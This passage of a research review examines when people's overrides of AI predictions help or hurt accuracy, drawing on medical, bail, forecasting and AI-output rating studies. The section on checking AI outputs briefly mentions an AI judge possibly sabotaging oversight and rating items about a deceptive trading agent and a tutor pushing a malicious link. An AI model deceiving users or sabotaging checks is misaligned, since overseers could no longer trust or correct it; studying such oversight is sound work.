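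Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's support. US participants rated the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. The ratings for the nonstandard dose were 5.16 and 4.74, so the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points in both cases. Among German physicians, it raised the rating by about 0.8 points for the nonstandard dose and had no clear effect for the standard one.

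*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect doctors when AI products injure patients despite proper use. In an Alabama case over heart-screening software, the developer had escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. Such laws might reduce doctors' legal risk when they follow a wrong AI but not when they overrule one, which would strengthen the incentive to agree.

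### Did blame change judges' decisions?

The mock-jury studies measure how much jurors blame doctors, but not whether that blame makes doctors override less. Albright studied how bail recommendations affected judges' decisions in Kentucky. Judges there could already hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how risk was calculated.

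Lenient decisions became more common after this recommendation was introduced, as would be expected if recommendations let judges share the blame when a released defendant commits a crime. If recommendations only informed judges about risk, this one should have changed nothing. Some judges may not have asked about risk before the law required it, but Albright estimates that judges were already using risk information in about 80% of cases, so this can't explain most of the change.

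The share of lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, for people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed an algorithm to recognise that these defendants were low-risk.

Albright infers the role of blame from this pattern and doesn't measure it. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it indicated what the legislature wanted, or because they had to give a reason for departing from it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright doesn't test whether the additional lenient decisions were right.

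## Checking AI outputs: how assistance reduces useful disagreement

In the cases so far, people used an AI's prediction to make a decision about a car, a patient or a defendant. AI developers also pay people to judge what AI systems produce. A rater might check whether a chatbot's answer is true, choose the better of two replies, or check an AI agent's work for signs of deception. Developers then train models to produce output that raters approve of, so a rater who approves a convincing falsehood makes similar falsehoods more likely.

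AI systems now do much of the checking of AI outputs, because they are cheaper than people and often more accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers still need people, because an AI judge may be better overall but worse on particular problems, and it can't reliably work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. A sufficiently capable AI judge might also sabotage the checking.

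Adding a second AI judge helps less than expected because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

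A person can be more useful than a second AI even if she is less accurate. Suppose an AI judge is right on 80 of 100 items. A second AI is right on the same 80 and 5 more, so it could correct 5 errors. A person is right on only 70, but 15 of those are items the first AI got wrong, so she could correct 15 errors. Correcting them without adding new errors requires telling those 15 items from the 25 that she got wrong and the first AI got right.

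### How often only the people were right

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) counted such cases among 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items required judging whether an AI had been deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Others tested reasoning or knowledge of facts and cultures. The 416 raters came from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants.

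Three people judged each item without help, and the researchers took their most common answer as the committee's. They compared it with the answers of two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These are the results for Sonnet, as percentages of all items:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8 | 12.7 | 62.5 |
| Committee wrong | 15.5 | 22.0 | 37.5 |
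| Total | 65.3 | 34.7 | 100 |

The figures fit the identity for disagreements, since 62.5 − 65.3 and 12.7 − 15.5 both equal −2.8. The committee was right in 45% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right.

Someone who always chose the right answer when either Sonnet or the committee had it would score 78.0%, the highest score possible from choosing between their answers. That is Sonnet's 65.3% plus the 12.7% of items that only the committee got right. Both got the remaining 22.0% wrong.

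The ceiling isn't a realistic target, though, because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always chose correctly between Sonnet's answers and coin tosses would score about 83%, even though the coin tosses contain no information.

A comparison with Gemini gives better evidence that people added something. On the 3,163 held-out test items, unassisted committees were right 64.6% of the time and Gemini 64.9%, but the committees' errors overlapped less with Sonnet's than Gemini's did. Always picking the correct answer when either Sonnet or the committee had it would give 79.1% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini.

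People and Sonnet still shared many errors. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13% of items, and the ceiling would have been 87%.

The researchers also wanted tasks that left room for improvement, so they reviewed more than forty benchmarks and required a screening model to score below 70%. This excluded several benchmarks on which models were already nearly perfect. We therefore can't infer from the 12.7% how often people could correct an AI on easier tasks, or how often they could correct today's strongest models.

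On some tasks, nearly all the useful disagreements corrected one kind of error, either Sonnet's misses or its false alarms. Among one set of household-robot tasks, committees refused 63 that Sonnet would have accepted, and 48 of those refusals were correct. Among reports from an AI trading agent that had received insider tips, committees cleared 35 that Sonnet had called deceptive, and they were correct on 31.

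### What AI help did to people's answers

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help, with three people judging each item under each kind. In the first, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short argument for each. The suggestions appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so that raters wouldn't simply take the first. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

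The table compares committees with and without a model's help, split by whether that model had answered the item correctly on its own. The shares for items the model got right are derived from the paper's other figures.

| Committee | Right when the model was wrong | Right when the model was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Sonnet: no help | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Compared with Sonnet: suggested answers | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
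| Compared with Gemini: no help | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| Compared with Gemini: smaller questions | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

Suggested answers hardly changed the committees' overall accuracy, but they reduced the share of items that the committee got right and Sonnet got wrong from 12.7% to about 7%. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either Sonnet or the committee had it would score about 72%, down from 78.0%. A developer who already has Sonnet's answers would therefore have less to gain from the committee's.

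When the robot's plan was detailed and unsafe, committees without help judged it correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. Committees with help were better at recognising safe plans. But in a safety check, approving a dangerous plan may be much worse than refusing a harmless one, so the lost corrections can matter more than the overall score.

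Offering alternatives did not prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the chatbot replies. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time, although some of these items may also have misled people without help.

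In one case, a trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips and then told its manager about the tips. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and all three raters who worked without help agreed with the key. Three other raters were shown an argument for each answer, and all three called the report deceptive, with less confidence on average than the first group.

The smaller questions were meant to focus people's effort where Gemini was unsure. But on the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so most raters were reviewing its answers instead of adding their own.

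### How far the comparison can be trusted

The researchers collected judgments with and without help in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the comparisons are observational. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people made the unassisted judgments on the robot tasks, compared with 21 who saw suggestions and 43 who saw smaller questions.

With both kinds of help, committees did better on the items the model got right and worse on those it got wrong, as one would expect if the help drew people towards the model's answers. A difference in skill between the groups can't easily explain this pattern, because weaker raters would normally do worse on both sets of items.

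However, the comparison uses the answers the models gave on their own, not the advice that raters saw. For the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters. On the factual questions, suggested answers lowered committee accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. Across the other datasets, accuracy rose by about 1.3 points with suggestions. Poor suggestions may therefore explain some of the lost corrections, and better tools could improve those suggestions.

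AI assistance can work well in other settings. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking the legal requirements for default judgments, which are rulings against defendants who don't respond to a lawsuit. The AI was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who had its help caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from following its correct advice than they lost from following its wrong advice.

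### When there are several possible answers

With more than two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong one may choose another wrong one, which makes overriding harder to justify.

As before, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, and let *w* and *c* be the shares of wrong and correct predictions that a person overrides. Let *s* be the share of her overrides of wrong predictions in which she finds the right answer. Overriding raises accuracy only if

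***w* / *c* > *a* / [(1 − *a*) × *s*].**

In a yes-or-no task, *s* is 1, so this is the usual break-even ratio. If she finds the right answer only half the time, the ratio doubles.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 420 people on harder tasks, including expert science questions, long stories, reasoning puzzles and deception. On the items where the model was least confident, they also showed some people its two most likely answers with explanations.

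The results for that kind of help cover 122 items, and the model alone got 76 of them wrong. On those 76, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time, and 22% of the adopted answers were right, presumably because the other suggestion was sometimes correct. When people rejected the suggestions, they were right only 28.9% of the time.

For every 100 answers on these items, 39 rejected the model's suggestions, but only about 11 of those were right and 28 were different wrong answers. If people found the right answer this rarely when they overrode an AI that is right 75% of the time, the break-even ratio would rise from 3 to about 10.

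The figures don't show that people would have done better by rejecting more suggestions. The difference between 22% and 28.9% could easily be due to chance, and people may have rejected suggestions mainly when they already knew something about the question.

People who saw the two suggestions were right 38.3% of the time over all 122 items, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. They were right on 24.6% of the items the model got wrong, which added 15.3 points to its accuracy, and wrong on 39.1% of the items it got right, which took away 14.7 points. The gain was slightly larger than the loss, despite the lower percentage, because the model got most items wrong.

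On the items the model got wrong, people were right only 19.3% of the time without help and 24.6% with suggestions, a rise that could be chance. Suggestions therefore did not reduce useful corrections here, though they seem to have done so in the study by Shi and colleagues. The results may differ because people working alone got few of these questions right, so they had few correct answers to give up.

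Xu and colleagues also tried splitting tasks into smaller questions and having GPT-5-mini combine the answers. This helped with factual questions that required several separate searches, but it failed on all 17 deception items, whereas unassisted committees had got 9 of them right. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

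### Choosing an answer by confidence

In routing, a developer collects the human's and the AI's answers separately, without showing people the AI's answer, and lets a computer choose between them. A simple version uses the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is above some threshold and the human's answer otherwise. Another adjusts the human and AI confidence scales to make them comparable, then picks the answer with the higher confidence.

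Suppose the system uses the human answer for a share *m* of items. On those items, people are right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *b*. Then

**accuracy with routing = AI accuracy + *m*(*h* − *b*).**

People don't have to be better than the AI overall, but they do have to be better on the items the system sends them.

This was hard to achieve in practice. Xu and colleagues found that routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to only 69.3%, although a perfect chooser could have reached about 78%. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment method, and pairing of people and model. Even when they picked the policy that did best on the test items for each combination, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

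That is a demanding comparison, because a developer may not know in advance whether people or the model will do better on a given dataset. Across all test items, routing between Sonnet and unassisted committees raised accuracy from 67.0% to about 68%, a small gain given that the ceiling was 79.1%.

Part of the problem is that confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right. If you picked one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for Gemini, and 64% when agreement among committee members was used as the measure of confidence. Guessing would give 50%. On the deception tasks in the study by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence did no better than guessing.

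Adjusting confidence scores doesn't solve this. It can make answers with 70% confidence right about 70% of the time, but it mostly leaves answers in the same order of confidence. If right and wrong answers have similar scores, no threshold will separate them.

Even when low confidence correctly signals that a model is doing poorly, people may do poorly too. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which no more than three of Sonnet's five attempts agreed. When only one of the two, Sonnet or the committee, was right, the committee was right in 33 of 50 cases on the cultural questions but only 11 of 28 on the reasoning puzzles.

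The opposite problem arises when a model is confidently wrong. On 39 items about unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, while the committee was right. The system that picked the more confident answer chose Sonnet's on all 39, because it settled ties in Sonnet's favour.

With Gemini, the same system used 86 of the 418 available human corrections. Its accuracy gain of 0.9 percentage points implies that it also replaced nearly 60 correct Gemini answers with wrong ones. A system with a fixed threshold used human answers less often, on 54 of 3,163 items, and its accuracy barely improved.

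Clues other than confidence may work better on particular tasks. The cultural questions asked people to mark each of several answers true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true and the committee disagreed with it, the committee was right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. Using the committee's answer in those cases would have added 73 correct answers. But the researchers found this pattern after seeing the results, and it depends on a quirk of the dataset, in which 93% of questions have exactly one true answer.

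Rules of this kind may not carry over to new tasks. Shi and colleagues turned the patterns that Xu and colleagues found into written instructions for a language model, which decided from each question whether a person or an AI should answer. On average, accuracy was about one point lower than with the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Assistance also made raters' answers less useful for routing. When Sonnet was wrong, the system that picked the more confident answer was right 7.2 percentage points less often with raters who had seen Sonnet's suggestions than with raters who had worked alone. In the insider-trading case, Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a threshold to send the item to people. The raters who worked alone would have corrected the error, but those who saw the suggestions would not have.

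### Fact-checking, where routing worked

Jain and colleagues had more success with a single task. Their AI searched the web to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of people working without it. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often it reached the same verdict.

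They used the human verdict for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%. These sentences were 14.6% of the total and people were 10.8 points more accurate on them, so the formula gives a gain of 1.6 points. Accuracy rose to 89.3%.

Routing probably worked here because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were hard for the AI. There was also only one task, whereas Shi and colleagues fitted each policy to several very different tasks at once. However, Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so they may have slightly overestimated it.

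They then tested whether AI help would improve people's verdicts on the difficult sentences. Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When people saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI got right. On sentences it got wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did not seem to mislead people.

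With this evidence, the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, and routing reached 91.3% accuracy overall. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

By a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% over the full set of sentences, perhaps because of practice. Routing still beat the AI alone, reaching 90.3% accuracy, but showing people the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences.

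## What makes overriding help: skill, private information and shared errors

Most people in the cases so far lowered accuracy by overriding an AI, but some raised it, including the best Stall Catchers players and a minority of the bail judges. Whether a person's overrides help depends on how good she is at the task compared with the AI, whether she has information the AI lacks, and how often the two make the same mistakes.

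### People who are more accurate than the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. To combine results from different tasks, the researchers expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*.

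| People with AI, compared with | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with an AI than without one, but not as well as whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Where the AI alone did better than people alone, overriding it did more harm than good on average.

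Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for several tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying photographs of birds, the figures were 81% and 90%. Compared with always accepting the AI's answer, overriding meant four fewer correct answers per 100 reviews but 17 more per 100 birds. The AI was wrong about 27 birds in 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors and replaced at most 10 correct answers with wrong ones.

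Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. In the ten datasets described earlier, however, more skilled people were not systematically better at judging advice. But their overrides would still be right more often, because they are right more often to begin with. Suppose two groups adopt 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice, as people did in those datasets, and their errors are independent of the AI's. With a 73% accurate AI, a group that is right 55% of the time alone would finish below the AI, at 63%, while a group that is right 81% of the time alone would finish above it, at 81%.

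Skill alone can therefore explain why people beat the AI on birds, but not why they improved from 81% to 90% with its advice. To improve that much, they must have judged the advice unusually well or made very different mistakes from the AI's.

Most of the AIs in that analysis are now old. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), a second analysis by the same researchers, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find the papers and extract their results. It reports that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, or 0.20 worse without eight outlying experiments.

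The two analyses share almost no studies, so the newer one is good evidence that the shortfall persists with newer AI systems. It is weaker evidence about overrides, because its outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, though an AI from a different company found no wrong figures in another 30.

Inexperience with the AI may explain part of the shortfall. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers during the task, and the typical experiment had 30 trials and no practice.

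Among conditions with AI explanations, people working with AI did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the person alone and the AI alone when they got feedback, and 0.31 worse when they didn't. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Feedback did little to help the physicians who saw their imaginary patients recover and still misjudged a useless drug.

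The evidence on skill supports letting people override freely if they are more accurate than the AI, and limiting overrides by less accurate people unless they have shown that they can choose the right cases to override. An organisation can compare each person's accuracy with the AI's by collecting their judgments before they see its answer. It has to repeat the comparison whenever it upgrades the AI, since a person who was more accurate than the old version may not be more accurate than the new one.

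### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

A person who is less accurate than an AI overall can still improve on it if she has private information, as the hotline staff did. But people may use such information badly.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong argue that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give the algorithm roughly the same weight each time. They should give it nearly full weight when they have no information that it lacks, and much less when they have important information that it lacks.

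Suppose a shop sells 100 bottles of a drink in an ordinary week and 160 when there is a festival nearby, which happens one week in ten. An algorithm forecasts 100 every week because it has no data on festivals. The shop's manager knows when there is a festival, but her forecasts are 20 bottles too high every week.

| Forecast | Ordinary week (sales: 100) | Festival week (sales: 160) | Average error over ten weeks |
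|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Manager alone | 120 | 180 | 20 |
| Halfway between the two | 110 | 140 | 11 |
| Algorithm, plus 50 for the festival | 100 | 150 | 1 |

If she always goes halfway, she departs from the algorithm too much in ordinary weeks and too little in festival weeks, and her average error is almost twice the algorithm's. No other fixed weight would beat the algorithm either, so a company that looked only at averages might stop her from changing forecasts at all and lose the one thing she knows that the algorithm doesn't. She could cut the algorithm's average error from 6 bottles to 1 by changing the forecast only for the festival, even though she underestimates its effect by 10 bottles.

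In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. People tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's at a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, although they still couldn't see how it used them. In a third, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which cut the error by 34%.

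A list of the algorithm's inputs helps by showing people what the algorithm leaves out, which is where they are most likely to have something to add. The explanations in the car experiment instead gave people reasons to accept a verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* takes the same idea further. It proposes that companies ask people how much the algorithm should adjust for information it doesn't have, instead of asking for their own forecasts. A mathematical model in the paper shows that this gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors. The shop manager's forecasts are consistently 20 too high, so a computer that collected them could learn to subtract 20. If her errors were random, 20 too high one week and 20 too low the next, the computer couldn't correct them, but her estimate of the festival's effect would still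 be useful.

A sensible rule would therefore allow an override only if the person can name a fact the AI didn't have, and would limit the change to what that fact justifies. Reviewers would still have to check that the fact matters, because some don't, such as the out-of-state addresses that swayed the weaker bail judges.

### Hiring managers and sales planners

Companies have long let managers overrule statistical predictions, so there is evidence from ordinary work as well as experiments.

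Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendations but could hire someone else. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overrode the test more often hired workers who left sooner. The researchers also examined output per hour at some of the firms and found it unlikely that these managers were giving up longer service for some other quality.

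Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers. That should not have happened if they made exceptions only when they knew something useful, so Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

This finding is about managers, not individual exceptions. Nobody knows how long the applicants whom managers passed over would have stayed, so some exceptions, perhaps many, may have been right. The finding supports limiting how many exceptions a manager may make, at least in these firms. A similar limit would have done little to improve the bail judges' decisions, because their override rates were only weakly related to their skill.

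Researchers can check each change to a sales forecast because the company eventually learns how much it sold. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. At each company, a computer forecast a product's sales and a planner could adjust the forecast, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances such as a promotion. The researchers could then compare the error before and after the adjustment.

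Adjustments raised accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help, but small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues take this as a sign of general optimism.

An adjustment in the right direction still increases a forecast's error if it is more than twice as large as it should be. For example, if a planner raises a forecast from 100 to 120, the error falls only if sales are above 110.

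The shop manager's changes would follow the same pattern as the planners'. By always going halfway, she makes nine small upward changes of 10 bottles, all harmful, and one large change of 40 that removes two thirds of the error. Constant weighting could explain part of the pattern in these companies, though the planners may also have made small changes to look busy or to please the sales department.

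A company loses little accuracy by banning small adjustments, because an adjustment can't reduce an error by more than its own size. It could also ask for a written reason before anyone raises a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, concluded from the same four companies that planners adjusted forecasts far too often.

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. The result is by product, so it doesn't show what share of planners or individual adjustments improved accuracy.

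### When the person and the AI have seen the same evidence

Private information is valuable because it lets a person be right where the AI is wrong. The more the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's, the less often this happens, and people often fail to notice the overlap. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper on radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. They found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and treated the two as independent when they were related. The paper recommends giving each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes.

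Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, calculate how much accuracy is lost by ignoring the overlap between a person's information and an AI's. In their model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown number, such as the price a house will fetch. There are many small, equally reliable cues about this number, and each of the two averages the cues it has seen. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's cues that the person has also seen.

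Each estimate has a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error and grows with the number of cues. Let *B* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *H* that of the person's cues and *A* that of the AI's. The person knows all three and weights each source by its precision. This is the best policy if she and the AI have no cues in common, but if they do, she counts the shared cues twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

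With *T* = *B* + *H* + *A*, the expected squared errors are

- person alone: 1 / (*B* + *H*)
- AI alone: 1 / (*B* + *A*)
- person with the AI's advice: 1 / *T* + 2*λA* / *T*²

The term with *λ* is the cost of overlap. Comparing the three errors gives two thresholds for the AI's precision. Advice makes the person more accurate only if

***A* > (*B* + *H*)(2*λ* − 1),**

and the AI alone is more accurate than the person with advice if

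**2*λA*(*B* + *A*) > *H* × *T*.**

They imply the following when *B* and *H* are both 1, which makes an AI with a precision of 1 exactly as good as the person.

| Overlap | Advice helps the person if the AI's precision is above | The AI alone beats the person with advice above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Between the two thresholds, the person with advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. More overlap narrows this range from both ends. A weak AI adds little new information, but the person still gives it full weight, so its advice can make her less accurate. A strong AI already uses many of her cues, and she makes its good estimate worse by counting them again. In this example the range disappears at 75% overlap, and whichever of the two is more accurate should then decide alone.

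In the model, someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse with advice than without it, and would never do worse than the AI alone.

Amin and colleagues expect the overlap between what people know and what the AI uses in a given field to stay roughly constant as AI improves, because a better AI picks up more cues from the same pool, including some that people know and some that they don't. They conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep double-counting the cues they share with it, the AI alone will eventually be more accurate than people using it.

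However, the second inequality can hold only if 2*λA* is greater than *H*, which means that the AI has more than half of the person's cues. If the AI lacks at least half of them, because nobody records them or it can't access them, then in this model the AI alone never outperforms the person with advice, however many other cues it collects.

The thresholds are hard to apply directly, because Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work. Real people also don't know an AI's precision exactly, and the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Still, the model gives a hospital good reason to show a doctor the AI's answer and let her override it if she examines the patient while the AI reads only the scan. If both read only the same scan, her agreement or disagreement is weak evidence of whether the AI is right. A reviewer with other evidence, such as an earlier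 scan or a biopsy, would then be more useful than another person looking at the same scan.

### Conditions that hold in any yes-or-no task

The thresholds in that model depend on its assumptions about cues and weights. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, assume nothing about how the person or the AI reaches an answer. They need only the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the truth. The team's gain over the AI is corrective overrides minus detrimental ones, as before. If people never change an answer that the AI confirms, the gain over the person alone has a matching form:

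**team accuracy − unaided accuracy = wrong answers given up − right answers given up**

where each term is a share of all cases. The team beats both the person and the AI exactly when both gains are positive. Campagner and colleagues call the first condition human correction, and it is the familiar requirement that more than half of all overrides are right. They call the second algorithmic correction, and it requires that most changes of mind are improvements.

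If it is clear whether the AI or the doctors are better alone, a hospital only needs to check whether the team beats the better of the two, since it would then also beat the other. If the AI is better, the hospital should review the cases in which doctors overrode it. If the doctors are better, it should review the cases in which they changed their minds after seeing the AI's prediction.

When people sometimes abandon an answer that the AI confirms, both gains change by the same amount. They rise with each shared error that someone corrects and fall with each shared right answer that someone changes to a wrong one.

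Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven medical studies in which clinicians answered first, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Their published counts also give the share of overrides that were right and the break-even ratio for each study:

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Share of overrides that are right | Times likelier to override a wrong prediction | Break-even ratio |
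|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 45% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 48% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 69% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 60% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Colonoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 74% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

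Clinicians using AI were more accurate than either clinicians alone or the AI alone in the three studies where clinicians alone did better than the AI, and in none of the four where the AI did better. The 2024 meta-analysis had the same split. The largest gain was on spine X-rays, but it is based on seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

In all seven studies, most changes of mind were improvements. The four failures came from overrides. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less willing to correct it.

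Their own counts suggest a different explanation, which is that clinicians in the four failures were reluctant to change their minds even when they should have. They kept 59% to 84% of the wrong answers that the AI had correctly contradicted, compared with about 20% in the X-ray and colonoscopy studies. They were no more deferential than clinicians in the three successes. When their first answer was correct and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, compared with 64% to 90% in the successes. The colitis group kept 66% of its wrong answers after correct AI advice but still succeeded, because the AI corrected the clinicians less often than they corrected it.

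These conditions describe what must be true of the results but don't show how to achieve it. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, which shows that a rule for combining two judgments can't generally guarantee complementarity if it uses only their overall accuracy. Something about the individual case also has to indicate who is right.

### What happens as the AI gets more accurate

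If the rates at which people override correct and wrong predictions stay the same, their overrides become less useful as the AI gets more accurate. People in the ten datasets were 2.5 times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a correct one, which raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 71% of the time. At the rates in the colonoscopy study, overriding would help until the AI was right about 88% of the time.

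But the ratio can rise or fall as an AI improves, depending on which errors disappear. Suppose an AI is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, and in 50 of those a person has a decisive fact that the AI lacks. She overrides it in all 50. In the other 950 cases she has no such fact, but she still overrides 3% of the AI's predictions, whether they are right or wrong. She corrects about 54 errors and makes 24 correct predictions wrong, for a net gain of about 30 correct predictions.

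A new version makes only 50 errors. If they are the 50 she can recognise, she corrects all of them and wrongly overrides about 28 correct predictions. She still gains more than 20 correct decisions, and her ratio of 33 is well above the break-even ratio of 19.

If the new version instead has the facts that only she used to know, she can't recognise any of the remaining 50 errors. If she still overrides 3% of predictions, she corrects one or two errors and makes about 28 correct predictions wrong, so she now lowers accuracy.

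Both versions are right 95% of the time, and she overrides the first in about 8% of cases and the second in 3%. Neither override rate shows whether she should be allowed to keep overriding. To find out, an organisation would have to check a sample of her overrides against the truth after each upgrade. It should also check whether she is only making up for a badly placed threshold, as the Dane County judge partly did, because it could move the threshold instead.
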